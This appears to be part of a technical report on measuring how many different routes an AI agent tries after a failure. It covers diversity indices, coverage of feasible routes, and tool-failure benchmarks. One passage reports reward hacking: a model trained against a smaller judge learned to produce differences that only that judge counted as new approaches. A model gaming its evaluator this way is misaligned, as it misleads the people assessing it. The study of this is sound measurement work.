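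This is the comparison that matters for agents like X and Y. Almost any measure can distinguish an agent that only uses the database from one that tries everything. It is harder to distinguish an agent that tries three routes from one that tries four, because both produce plenty of different text.

### Training for variety

Developers may want to train models to try more approaches, and a poor measure can mislead them. Lee and colleagues trained small models with rewards for correct answers, and in some cases added a reward for variety in embeddings, wording or equations. They then estimated how many approaches appeared, on average, in 16 correct solutions. For the model with 3 billion parameters, the two judges gave these numbers:

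| Training | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.13 |
| Correct answers only | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Correct answers and varied embeddings | 1.85 | 1.77 |
| Correct answers and varied wording | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| Correct answers and varied equations | 1.88 | 1.71 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than the untrained one. The models rewarded for varied wording or equations maintained their scores on those measures during training, but they didn't clearly use more approaches than the model rewarded only for correct answers. Three repetitions of the training gave the same result. Both judges found the overall decline, but one ranked the model rewarded for varied equations highest among the trained models and the other ranked it lowest, so differences of this size shouldn't be used to rank models.

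To find out where the extra variety had come from, the researchers split the mean distance into two parts:

mean distance = α · w + (1 − α) · b

Here α is the share of pairs with the same approach, w is the mean distance within those pairs, and b is the mean distance between solutions with different approaches. Textual diversity rose between training steps 25 and 100, and 80.6% of the rise came from greater distances between solutions with the same approach, as the model learned to write one approach in more ways.

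The same calculation works for a log of attempts. With the edit distance that charges 0.5 for changed arguments, 10 of X's 15 pairs share a route, and their mean distance is 0.45. They contribute 10/15 × 0.45 = 0.30 to X's mean of 0.63, or nearly half. Two of Y's pairs share a route, with a mean distance of 0.25, and they contribute 0.03 to Y's mean of 0.89. If the route classes are sound, an analyst who has to report a distance can also report how much of it comes from rewording.

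Losing approaches may not be inevitable. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a training reward that counts spread only among correct solutions. It reports more distinct strategies on problems that all the compared models could solve, with the number of correct solutions held equal.

Trying different approaches seems to help when they differ in more than wording. Lee and colleagues built sets of solutions of equal size and equal expected quality that covered one, two or four approaches. With 16 solutions and a majority vote on the answer, going from one approach to four raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 58.1% to 64.9%, and that of Llama-3.2-3B from 45.0% to 57.4%. GPT-4o-mini gained 6.4 points when a stronger model suggested the approaches and 2.4 when it came up with them itself. The gain also depends on whether the model can carry out the alternatives. Training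 a model to look for several approaches raised its accuracy by 11.7 points on problems where it could carry them out. On 30 problems where it couldn't, accuracy rose by 3.5 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

The researchers then tried rewarding the model for the number of approaches that a judge counted, but this failed. They used a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and gave each correct solution a larger reward if few others shared its group. In one version the reward was 1/√n, where n is the size of the group. After training, the smaller judge's count had fallen by 18%, and the count from GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, had fallen by 38%. By GPT-5.2's count, all three versions of the reward ended with fewer approaches than training on correct answers alone. The model had apparently learned to produce differences that only the smaller judge counted as new approaches.

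### What carries over to blocked agents

The percentages in that study should not be applied to agents. The solutions were correct, independent of each other and written for problems chosen because they allow several approaches. A blocked agent's attempts have failed, and it makes each one after seeing the earlier ones. Mathematical approaches also differ by method, whereas an agent's routes differ by the resources they depend on.

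The two causes of error do have close equivalents in agents' logs. Logins, file listings and shared computations appear whatever the route, and a reworded query is a paraphrase. I see no reason for a text distance to handle these better in a log than in a proof, and long results that repeat the same data could increase the error. The failure of the judge's reward is also a warning that developers should not evaluate an agent with the same judge they used to train it to raise a route count.

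An experimenter can often test whether two of an agent's attempts take the same route by running the second with the fault that stopped the first still in place and seeing whether it fails too. This is an advantage over grouping mathematical proofs, where deciding whether two proofs use the same approach is partly a matter of taste.

### Checking a grouping on agent logs

A grouping method needs to be tested before anyone uses it to compare agents. *Skill Coverage* (2026) has a sensible procedure for checking the language model that labels its agents' logs. Two people label a sample independently, the model judge labels the same sample, and only then do the researchers freeze the prompt and run it on everything else. The evaluator should develop the prompt on separate pairs, as Lee and colleagues did, so that the judge's score doesn't include examples its prompt was written to fit.

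For blocked agents, the two people would look at pairs of attempts and answer one question: would the fault that stopped the first attempt also have stopped the second? About half the pairs should be ones that look likely to share a route. Otherwise most pairs may be obviously different and agreement will be high for no good reason. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, corrects for this:

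κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. In the mathematical study, the researchers had balanced the pairs, so c was about 0.5. The 80% agreement between people then corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6, and the judge's 85% to roughly 0.7. With only 80 pairs, the judge's true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 76% to 91%. Narrowing that to about 5 points either way would take some 200 pairs.

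The next check uses deliberate rewordings, which must be grouped into the same route as the attempts they came from. The evaluator takes real attempts and changes the phrasing of a query, the order of independent steps or the names of temporary files, then runs the new versions to confirm that the original fault still stops them. Some of the rewordings should be extensive, since an agent that has failed several times may change its query a lot.

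A judge that put everything in one class would pass that check, so the evaluator also needs pairs of routes known to be different, which the judge must keep separate. The most useful pairs are routes that look alike, such as the same query sent to the offline server and to a working backup, or the file export and the dashboard page, which end with the same computation. The evaluator can again confirm each label by blocking one route and running the other.

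The two results belong together in one score:

D = (share of different-route pairs kept apart) − (share of rewordings split)

A judge that always merges or always splits scores 0. *trajectory-judge* (2026) shows why the subtraction matters, in a test of whether a model can spot faults that researchers had inserted into agents' runs. The model saw only the request and the final reply. It flagged 45% of the runs in which the fault had not changed the outcome, but it also flagged about 40% of the original, faultless versions, so the difference was only 0.048.

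Finally, a second judge from another developer should group all the attempts again. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, had Gemini 3.7 Flash re-score every run, and the two judges agreed on 95.9% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.91. High agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with known pairs, since the same wording may mislead both models. The evaluator should also check whether the conclusion holds with both judges, because they can agree on most pairs and still rank closely matched agents differently.

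Some pairs will still be doubtful. The evaluator can then count the routes twice, first merging every doubtful pair and then splitting them all. If nobody could tell whether the database wordings were one route or several, X would have between 2 and 5 routes and Y between 4 and 5, and the evaluator could not conclude from the log alone that Y had tried more.

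## Summarising the spread in one number

Once every attempt has a route class, an agent's log reduces to a list of counts. X has 5 database attempts and 1 file export. Y has 2 database attempts, 2 API calls, 1 file export and 1 dashboard attempt. Two such lists are easy to compare by eye, but an evaluator with hundreds of runs has to reduce each list to one number. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and several of the most useful indices come from ecology.

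### The effective number of routes

The simplest index is the number of classes, which is 2 for X and 4 for Y. It does not account for how often the agent used each route. An agent that split 100 attempts evenly between two routes would score the same as one that split them 99 to 1.

*Shannon entropy* takes the shares into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of attempts in class i. It is 0 when every attempt follows one route, and highest when the agent uses all its routes equally. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.65 bits for X and 1.92 bits for Y. Entropy is awkward to interpret because it isn't on the scale of routes. Four equally common routes have an entropy of 2 bits and eight have 3 bits, so doubling the number of routes raises the index by only half.

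An *effective number of routes* avoids this. It is the number of equally common routes that would give the same diversity value as the observed counts. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, describe a family of such numbers, which ecologists call Hill numbers:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The order q controls how much weight rare routes get. At q = 0, the value is the number of classes. At q = 1, the exponent is undefined, but the value approaches e^H as q approaches 1, with H in natural logarithms. At q = 2, the value is 1/Σpᵢ², where Σpᵢ² is the probability that two random draws from the shares give the same route.

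X's shares are 5/6 and 1/6, so H = (5/6) ln(6/5) + (1/6) ln 6 = 0.451, and its order-1 value is e^0.451 = 1.57. Its order-2 value is 1/(25/36 + 1/36) = 36/26 = 1.38. For Y, H = 1.330, so its order-1 value is e^1.330 = 3.78, and its order-2 value is 36/(4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 3.60.

| Effective number | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 (number of classes) | 2 | 4 |
| Order 1 (from the entropy) | 1.57 | 3.78 |
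| Order 2 (from the chance of a match) | 1.38 | 3.60 |
| Infinite order (1 divided by the largest share) | 1.20 | 3.00 |

Y's value stays close to 4 because Y used its routes fairly evenly. X's falls well below 2 because it made only one attempt outside the database.

Order 0, which Pasarkar and Dieng call uninformative, is more useful after a block because one attempt can be enough to show whether a route works. Orders 1 and 2 add information about how the agent divided its attempts.

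Higher orders also reduce the effect of labelling mistakes, but only in large samples. Suppose a judge wrongly puts one of X's rewordings in a new class. X's values at orders 0, 1 and 2 each rise by roughly half, to 3, 2.38 and 2.00. In a pool of 60 attempts with the same shares, one such mistake still raises order 0 from 2 to 3, but raises order 2 only from 1.38 to 1.44.

### The Vendi Score

Hill numbers treat any two classes as completely different. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, replace the classes with a similarity between every pair of items, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. For n attempts, the similarities form an n × n matrix K. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

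VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can replace the class shares in the entropy formula. The similarity function must be positive semidefinite, meaning that it never produces negative eigenvalues.

When similarity is 1 within a class and 0 between classes, the Vendi Score equals the order-1 effective number. X's matrix then has a 5 × 5 block of ones for the database attempts, a single 1 for the file export, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying an m × m block of ones by a column of m ones gives m times that column, so m is an eigenvalue of the block, and its other eigenvalues are 0. After division by 6, the matrix's non-zero eigenvalues are 5/6 and 1/6, the same as X's shares, so the score is 1.57. Y's non-zero eigenvalues are 2/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so its score is 3.78. Pasarkar and Dieng prove the general result and use it to define Vendi scores of every order.

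With graded similarity, two routes can count as partly different. Y's file export and dashboard attempt share one of their six causal links, so their similarity is 1/6. The two eigenvalues of 1/6 become 7/36 and 5/36, and Y's score falls slightly, to 3.76. If the two attempts had nearly everything in common, the score would approach 3, its value when they count as one route. An analyst who can't decide whether two attempts belong together can give them an intermediate similarity.

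However, the score also counts differences that have nothing to do with routes. Suppose similarity is 1 minus the edit distance that adds 0.5 for changed arguments. Two wordings of the database query then have a similarity of 0.5, and the scores become 3.71 for X and 4.54 for Y. X's score more than doubles, although X used only two routes. Similarities based on causal links don't have this problem because they ignore wording.

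Some researchers instead use the determinant of the similarity matrix, which is the product of its eigenvalues. Friedman and Dieng point out that any exact duplicate makes the determinant 0. In their study of agents on household tasks, Fu and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.0001 to each diagonal entry, and then take the nth root of the determinant. For the class similarities in the example, this would give 0.003 for X and 0.06 for Y. Adding 0.001 instead would give 0.01 and 0.13, so the values depend heavily on an arbitrary constant. The method is better suited to numerical features, which rarely coincide exactly, than to the routes of agents that repeat themselves.

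### Similarity between whole trajectories

A Vendi Score is only as sensitive to the order of steps as its similarity function. *Beyond Reward Maximization* introduces a *Temporal Vendi Score* for agents trained by reinforcement learning. It uses the same entropy of eigenvalues, but its similarity function accounts for the sequence of states and the temporal structure of the environment. In simple environments where the researchers controlled the number of ways to solve the problem, it ranked diversity more reliably than standard measures.

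*Many Ways to Succeed* (2026), a study of robot-control models, compares trajectories with a *global alignment kernel*. This kernel adds up contributions from every alignment of two sequences that keeps each sequence in order, whereas dynamic time warping uses only the best alignment. The result, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, could fill the similarity matrix for a set of agent trajectories. Using similarities taken directly from dynamic time warping is riskier because the matrix can then have negative eigenvalues.

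Such methods depend on the order of steps within each trajectory, but not on the order of the trajectories. If X had tried the file export first and then queried the database five times, every index described so far would be unchanged.

### Where mean pairwise distance goes wrong

Mean pairwise distance is popular because it is easy to compute, but it can rank two sets of attempts wrongly. Suppose two agents make six attempts each. The first alternates between two completely different routes, which are at distance 1 from each other, and tries each three times. The second tries six different routes, and every pair is at distance 0.5 because the routes share a login and a final calculation. The first agent gets a mean of 0.6 and the second gets 0.5, even though the second tried three times as many routes.

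| Agent | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes, far apart | 0.60 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Six routes, moderately different | 0.50 | 3.86 | 6 |

For the agent with two routes, 9 of the 15 pairs are at distance 1 and the rest at 0, so the average distance is 9/15 = 0.60. This agent scores higher than the one with six routes, although it would run out of alternatives much sooner. *Persona Generators* (2026), which builds varied sets of fictional people, describes a related problem in which maximising the average distance can produce sparse sets with large gaps.

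The Vendi Score gives the right order here only because the distance of 0.5 reflects a real difference in routes. If the six attempts were six wordings of one query, with a distance of 0.5 between each pair because their arguments differ, the score would still be 3.86.

Mean pairwise distance also becomes less sensitive as the number of routes grows. With k equally common and completely different routes, the expected distance between two random draws is 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two routes, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. Friedman and Dieng show that the Vendi Score doubles at each of these steps.

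### Sample size and rarefaction

An agent that makes more attempts has more chances to use a rare route, so both the number of classes and the entropy tend to rise with sample size. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) found that larger samples of text appeared to have a more varied vocabulary, and that comparing samples of 703 words or word pieces each greatly weakened this effect.

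Ecologists call this correction *rarefaction*. It asks how many classes we would expect to see in a smaller sample of a fixed size. Lee and colleagues call the expected number of approaches in N correct solutions cov@N, and the counts for 16 solutions in their training experiments are values of cov@16. For a pool of n attempts with nᵢ in class i, the usual estimate is

cov@N = Σ [1 − C(n − nᵢ, N) / C(n, N)]

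where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that a random subset of N attempts misses class i completely.

For N = 3, there are 20 possible subsets of X's six attempts. All of them include a database query, and 10 include the file export, so cov@3 is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. For Y, each class with two attempts appears in 16 of the 20 subsets and each class with one attempt appears in 10, so cov@3 is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.6. These values can be compared with the number of classes tried by an agent that made only three attempts.

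However, the formula assumes that attempts are interchangeable, which isn't true of successive attempts by one agent. X's first three attempts covered one class and Y's covered two, while random subsets covered 1.5 and 2.6 on average. The first attempts covered fewer classes because both agents began with the database and moved on later. Rarefaction suits a pool of independent runs, such as the first alternatives from 20 fresh starts. For attempts within a run, it is better to cut every log at the same attempt number.

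Drawing enough random samples gives the same answer as the formula. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu and colleagues compared two training methods on 441 mathematics problems that each method had solved at least eight times in 32 tries. For each method, they drew eight correct solutions 10,000 times and averaged the number of strategies. Requiring eight correct solutions excludes the hardest problems, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more varied on those.

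Mean pairwise distance doesn't need rarefaction. As *More Is Not More* (2026) explains, its expected value is the same for any number of independent draws, although small samples give noisier estimates.

Converting that distance into an effective number is less safe. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of observed pairs that differ to estimate the probability that two correct answers differ, and defines the effective number as 1 divided by the probability that they match. Only 2 of Y's 15 pairs match, so this method would give Y 7.5 effective routes, more than its six attempts or four classes. If no pairs matched, the result would be infinite. The estimated match probability is unbiased for independent draws, but its inverse is unreliable in a sample this small.

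### Counting only successful routes

Evaluators often care only about routes that work. Ko and colleagues define *effective strategy diversity* (ESD) and an entropy version (H-ESD) for a task that an agent runs K times:

ESD = U / K

H-ESD = 2^H / K

U is the number of distinct route classes among the successful runs, and H is the entropy of those classes in bits. The numerator of H-ESD is therefore the order-1 effective number of successful routes. K includes failed runs but not crashed ones. Both scores are 0 if no run succeeds.

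Both indices mix success with diversity, because failed runs count in the denominator but cannot add a route. Suppose two agents have the same four ways to succeed and use each equally often when they succeed. One always succeeds and the other succeeds in 20% of runs. Over 20 runs, the first would find 3.99 of the four routes on average and the second 2.57, giving ESDs of 0.20 and 0.13. The agents have the same preferences among successful routes, so the whole difference comes from their success rates.

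This is useful to someone who wants to know how many working alternatives an agent will find within a fixed budget. A varied set of failures doesn't help a company that needs the sales total. But the indices leave out most of the evidence about how widely an agent searches after a failure. For example, X and Y both have an ESD and H-ESD of 0 because the experimenter blocked every route they tried.

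Dividing by K also makes the scores depend on the number of runs. An agent that has four successful routes and uses all of them scores 0.40 after 10 runs and 0.20 after 20. Ko and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models over the same number of runs.

*EliteReplay* (2026) uses a similar count without the division. Its U@k is the expected number of distinct correct strategies among k samples, some of which may be incorrect. U@k also rises when a model becomes more accurate, whereas cov@N, as Lee and colleagues define it, holds the number of correct solutions fixed.

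The two kinds of count can be reported together. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPECTRUM*, did this for a model that they retrained five times on its own unfiltered programs:

| Measure | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the tests | 37.9% | 41.5% |
| Expected classes of correct program in 64 tries | 12.8 | 8.5 |
| Expected classes in 4 correct programs | 3.36 | 2.86 |

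Accuracy rose while variety fell, and variety fell even with the number of correct programs held equal (last row). The paper groups programs by code structure, so some of the lost classes may have been different ways of writing the same method. It also proves that success rates can't reveal such a change, since two models can have the same chance of success for every number of tries but divide their successes differently among solutions.

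d'Aliberti and colleagues found a similar gap in a frontier model. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol for eight answers to each of 128 graph-colouring problems, which require colouring linked points differently. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Across their tests, some much weaker models had more varied correct answers. They treat diversity as undefined, not zero, when a model gives fewer than two correct answers, because such a sample contains no pair to compare.

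### A benchmark of diversity measures

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on artificial data and on sentences from Wikipedia. They built series of five datasets, with each series varying mainly in one property: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how far apart the categories were. They scored each measure by the rank correlation between its ordering of the five datasets and the correct ordering, where 1 is perfect.

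On the artificial data, six measures had an average correlation of at least 0.9 for all three properties, with little variation between repetitions. None did so on Wikipedia sentences. The average correlation for mean pairwise distance was about half as high on Wikipedia as on the artificial data, and Su and colleagues advise against using this measure. Graph Entropy did best on Wikipedia, averaging 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Some other measures also scored higher than the Vendi Score there, but Su and colleagues suggest it as the next choice after Graph Entropy when no single property matters most, because it ranked the artificial datasets perfectly and takes much less computation. The distance between categories was the hardest property to detect, and no measure responded to just one property.

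These results don't transfer directly to agents' logs. Each dataset had 10,000 items, the measures had to work from embeddings without category labels, and the researchers checked only the order of the scores. A blocked agent may make only six attempts, many of them repeats, and the analyst may already know the routes. Some of the recommended measures work poorly under those conditions.

*Graph Entropy* converts each item's distances to the other items into shares, calculates the entropy of those shares, and adds up the results. Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the shares unchanged. Six slightly different wordings of one query, all equally far apart, would therefore get the same top score as six unrelated routes. The total also grows with the number of items, so it can't be used to compare logs of different lengths.

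*Chamfer Distance*, one of two measures they recommend for detecting the number of categories, is the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour. An exact repeat is at distance 0 from its nearest neighbour, so an agent that tried three routes twice each would score 0, the same as an agent that tried only the database.

The other measure, *MST Dispersion*, suits short logs better. It is the total length of the shortest network of links that connects all the items. With sound route classes, and attempts at distance 0 within a class and 1 between classes, it equals the number of classes minus one, so X scores 1 and Y scores 3. Without classes, it also includes the distances between rewordings.

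### What to report

The counts per class should always appear, because a reader can use them to calculate any of the Hill numbers and to see which routes the agent used. An effective number of order 1 is a reasonable choice for the summary, since it reflects both the number of routes and how evenly the agent used them. It should come with the sample size and an interval. For the example, the report would be:

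| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per class | Database 5, file export 1 | Database 2, reporting API 2, file export 1, dashboard page 1 |
| Effective number, order 1 | 1.57 | 3.78 |
| Sample size | 6 attempts in 1 run | 6 attempts in 1 run |
| 95% interval | Not available from one run | Not available from one run |

An evaluator with many tasks can get an interval for the average by *bootstrapping*. The evaluator draws a sample from the original tasks, with repeats allowed, recalculates the average, and does this many times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of those averages. Long and colleagues used 2,000 samples, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also resamples whole problems when comparing how many mathematical strategies models use.

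Resampling the attempts inside a run would be a mistake even if they were independent, because a sample with repeats usually leaves out some of the original attempts and can never contain a new route. Y's six attempts cover four classes, but resampling them gives an average of only 3.15. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) resamples individual movement clips to estimate the uncertainty of a Vendi Score, but losing a few clips matters less when the sample is large and each clip has others like it.

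The evaluator also has to say whether the number describes a typical run or all the runs together. Suppose an agent tries only the file export in half its runs and only the API in the other half. The effective number averages 1 within a run but is 2 for the pooled attempts. Pasarkar and Dieng describe the same distinction in ecology, where alpha diversity refers to single sites and gamma diversity to the whole region. The within-run average better indicates whether an agent changes route after a failure, because the pooled number can be high even if the agent never does.

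## Estimating how much of the feasible route space was covered

An effective number of routes describes how an agent divided its attempts, but not which routes it missed. Measuring coverage can identify the missed routes, but only if the evaluator has a list of the available ones.

### When the evaluator can list every route

If F is the feasible route set and T is the set of route classes the agent tried, then

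coverage = |T ∩ F| / |F|

In the example, F has four members. X tried only the file export, so its coverage is 1/4. Y tried everything except the finance bot, so its coverage is 3/4.

Infeasible attempts raise diversity without raising coverage. Suppose X had used attempt 5 to look for the total in a shared mailbox that the company deleted last year. This would be a new route class, so X's order-1 effective number would rise from 1.57 to 2.38, but its coverage would stay at 1/4 because the mailbox could not have produced the total. An agent that calls only nonexistent tools could score well on diversity with a coverage of 0. Coverage also doesn't distinguish a wild guess from a sensible attempt that turns out to be infeasible, such as checking the mailbox because the staff handbook still lists it.

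The result also depends on how carefully the evaluator drew up the list. If the evaluator had forgotten the finance bot, F would have three members and Y would appear to have covered everything. The evaluator also has to decide whether to give credit for routes that break a rule, such as logging in with a colleague's password to get the total. It seems better to leave such routes out of F and report them separately.

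An agent can reach high coverage without learning from its failures. If it picked at random among the five routes, including the database, it would have a (4/5)⁶ = 0.26 chance of missing any given feasible route in six attempts, so its average coverage would be 74%, about the same as Y's. An agent that never returned to a failed route would have covered all four feasible routes by attempt 4.

Full coverage is not a sensible aim for an agent whose first alternative works. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, gave five models planning tasks with several solutions and assigned each tool a cost. On the tasks that all five solved, the average cost was 12.94 for Gemini 3 Pro and 16.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing the lowest-cost route and stopping there is good planning but gives low coverage, so coverage is most useful when routes keep failing.

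### ToolMaze

Some benchmarks come with a list of routes because their designers built the alternatives in. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such benchmark, ToolMaze, with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task is a graph whose nodes are tool calls and whose links carry data from one call to the next. A language model assembles the graph, and the researchers enumerate its valid paths before a model writes the user's request. Another model then tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and the task stays in the benchmark only if the reconstruction matches the original.

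| Level | Structure | Valid paths per task | Average calls per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | One chain of tools | 1 | 5.3 |
| C2 | A chain with substitutes for one step | 2 | 5.8 |
| C3 | A choice between paths of several tools | 2 | 6.7 |
| C4 | Several such choices in one task | 6 on average | 11.0 |

Faults are either temporary or permanent, and the faulty tool returns either an error message or corrupted data, such as a negative price. In tasks with interchangeable tools, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, and the others work normally. An agent therefore can't avoid the fault by happening to start with a different tool.

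The *recovery rate* is the share of runs that recovered, among those that met the fault. Retrying after a temporary fault counts as recovery, and so does taking another path, or stopping when no path is left. The *recovery cost* of a run that met the fault is

cost = 1 − (c* / max(c, c*)) · s

where c is the number of calls the agent made from the fault to the end of the run, c* is the smallest number that would have sufficed, and s is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. An agent that needed four calls and made eight has a cost of 0.5, while a failed run costs 1.

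Zhu and colleagues tested nine models from the first half of 2026. These are the results with a prompt that warned of possible tool failures:

| Fault | Mean recovery rate, nine models | Recovery rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Recovery cost, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message, temporary | 81.4% | 90.2% | 29.7% |
| Error message, permanent | 38.1% | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Corrupted data, temporary | 27.7% | 55.0% | 49.4% |
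| Corrupted data, permanent | 17.6% | 29.4% | 63.5% |

The permanent error is the closest match to a block, and models recovered from it less than half as often as from a temporary one. Part of the gap comes from C1, where no other path exists and the agent should stop.

The number of remaining routes doesn't determine how hard recovery is. C2 and C3 both have two valid paths per task, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered from permanent errors in 72.6% of affected runs at C2 and 41.0% at C3. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 61.1% and 35.0%. Swapping one tool for another is apparently much easier than switching to a different sequence of tools.

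Some missed routes may reflect an agent's assumptions more than its ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered from 33.5% of permanent errors with a standard prompt and 53.1% after the warning, which also mentioned that different combinations of tools might work. An evaluator comparing coverage between agents should therefore give them all the same prompt. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery.

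The average recovery cost can distort comparisons between models because Zhu and colleagues divide the total cost by all runs, including those that never encountered the fault and so add nothing to the total. With the standard prompt at C2, this makes Qwen3.5-397B look slightly more efficient than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with average costs for permanent errors of 23.9% and 26.8%. Judging from the recovery rates, Qwen encountered the fault in only about 60 of its 100 runs and DeepSeek in 94. Dividing by those runs instead gives about 40% for Qwen and 29% for DeepSeek, which reverses the order.

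### Hell or High Water

Wang and colleagues guaranteed alternatives differently, by building a benchmark in which each question has at least two solutions. They made its 830 questions and 4,450 functions from an existing collection of questions paired with database queries, keeping only questions whose query contains a smaller query. For each question, one function runs the whole query, while two others run it in stages. The functions have uninformative names, such as function_987, and the agent has to search for them by description. When the benchmark disables the agent's first choice, the error message tells the agent to try another function.

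The models date from 2024, so their results are mainly of historical interest:

| Model | Accuracy, nothing disabled | Accuracy, first function disabled | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 44.9% |

Wang and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. In 57% of Gemini's 489 failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. In another 26%, it appeared but the agent didn't use it. In 12%, the agent found only part of the solution or called functions in the wrong order, and in 6% it called the right function but gave up on using it correctly. For GPT-4o's 511 failures, the shares were 53%, 25%, 9% and 14%, in the same order. So the agents missed most of these routes because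 they never found them, not because they considered and rejected them.

Adding irrelevant functions also increased failures. In a version without search, Gemini failed 211 questions when it had three functions to choose from and 510 when it had 81. The extra functions didn't change the feasible routes, but they made those routes harder to find. Coverage scores are therefore comparable only between agents that choose from the same set of tools.

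The two benchmarks give opposite results for longer alternatives. In ToolMaze, routes with several tools were harder to switch to. In *Hell or High Water*, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 43.2% of questions when its backup needed several calls and 38.3% when it needed one. For Llama 3.3, the figures were 49.5% and 30.0%. One possible reason for the difference is that solutions in *Hell or High Water* have at most three steps, while an agent at C3 in ToolMaze may have to abandon a longer path partway through. The agents' first choices in *Hell or High Water* also determined which kind of backup remained, so questions with single-call and multi-call backups may have differed in difficulty.

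Newer models do better at the simplest kind of switch. Sun and colleagues took 300 partly completed tasks, replaced the output of an important tool with an error, and added one substitute tool. They then classified the model's next action:

| Model | Used the substitute | Used another tool | Retried the same tool | Refused or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 46.3% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 28.3% | 24.3% | 3.0% |
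| GPT-5 | 76.3% | 17.3% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7% | 14.7% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0% | 18.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |

These are only first alternatives, and some actions in the third column may have started another workable route that wasn't on the list.

### Computing coverage from the benchmarks

Neither ToolMaze nor *Hell or High Water* reports route coverage, but an evaluator with the logs could compute it. At C2 and C3 in ToolMaze, a permanent fault leaves one valid route. Coverage in a run is then 1 if the agent called a tool that only this route uses, and 0 otherwise. The average over all runs that hit the fault is the share in which the agent started on the remaining route, whether or not it finished.

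C4 needs more care because counting whole paths can understate an agent's coverage. A task with two tools at one step and three at another has six paths. If one of the three tools fails permanently, four paths remain. An agent that switches to a working substitute and completes the task covers only 1/4 of them, even though it did nothing wrong. It is fairer to count only the alternatives at the blocked step. Two substitutes remain there and the agent tried one, so its coverage is 1/2. This also avoids counting two paths as different ways around the fault when they differ only at an unrelated step.

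To find out whether the agent would try the other substitute, the experimenter would have to disable each substitute after the agent uses it, as in the test of X and Y. This would require changing ToolMaze's rule of one fault per group of alternatives.

The published failures in *Hell or High Water* allow a rough estimate. Gemini answered 341 questions correctly and called at least part of a correct solution in about 90 of its failures, so it found at least part of a correct solution for about 431 of 830 questions, or 52%. GPT-4o was less accurate but also reached 52%, because it more often found the right function and then failed to use it. The 52% would be too high if some of those partial solutions involved only the disabled function. Excluding runs in which the agent never found any relevant function, and so never met the block, would raise the figure. Both issues could be resolved by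 checking the logs.

### Routes that fail together

Coverage counts every feasible route equally, but two routes that depend on the same resource protect less against failure than two that depend on separate resources. Suppose each route fails only when its resource does, which happens with probability 0.3. If the routes use separate resources that fail independently, both fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they share one resource, both fail with probability 0.3.

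Most real cases fall in between. If a shared resource fails with probability s, and each route also has its own resource that fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) = s + (1 − s) p²

With s = 0.2 and p = 0.125, each route still fails 30% of the time, but both fail together 21% of the time.

Y's coverage is 3/4 regardless of what its routes have in common. If all three failed independently, each with probability 0.3, they would all fail together 2.7% of the time. If the reporting API and the dashboard depended only on the same web server, all three would fail together 9% of the time, the same as for two independent routes.

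Researchers who design computer networks have measures for this problem. Yallouz and Orda (2016), in *Tunable QoS-Aware Network Survivability*, score a pair of paths by the probability that every link they share is working:

survivability = ∏ (1 − pₑ), over all links e in both paths

where pₑ is the probability that link e fails. Two routes that share a single resource with a failure probability of 0.3 would score 0.7. Two routes with nothing in common score 1, because the model assumes that at most one link fails at a time. That assumption is too optimistic for a blocked agent, which has already met one failure and may meet more. With independent failures, the separate routes in the example would still both fail 9% of the time.

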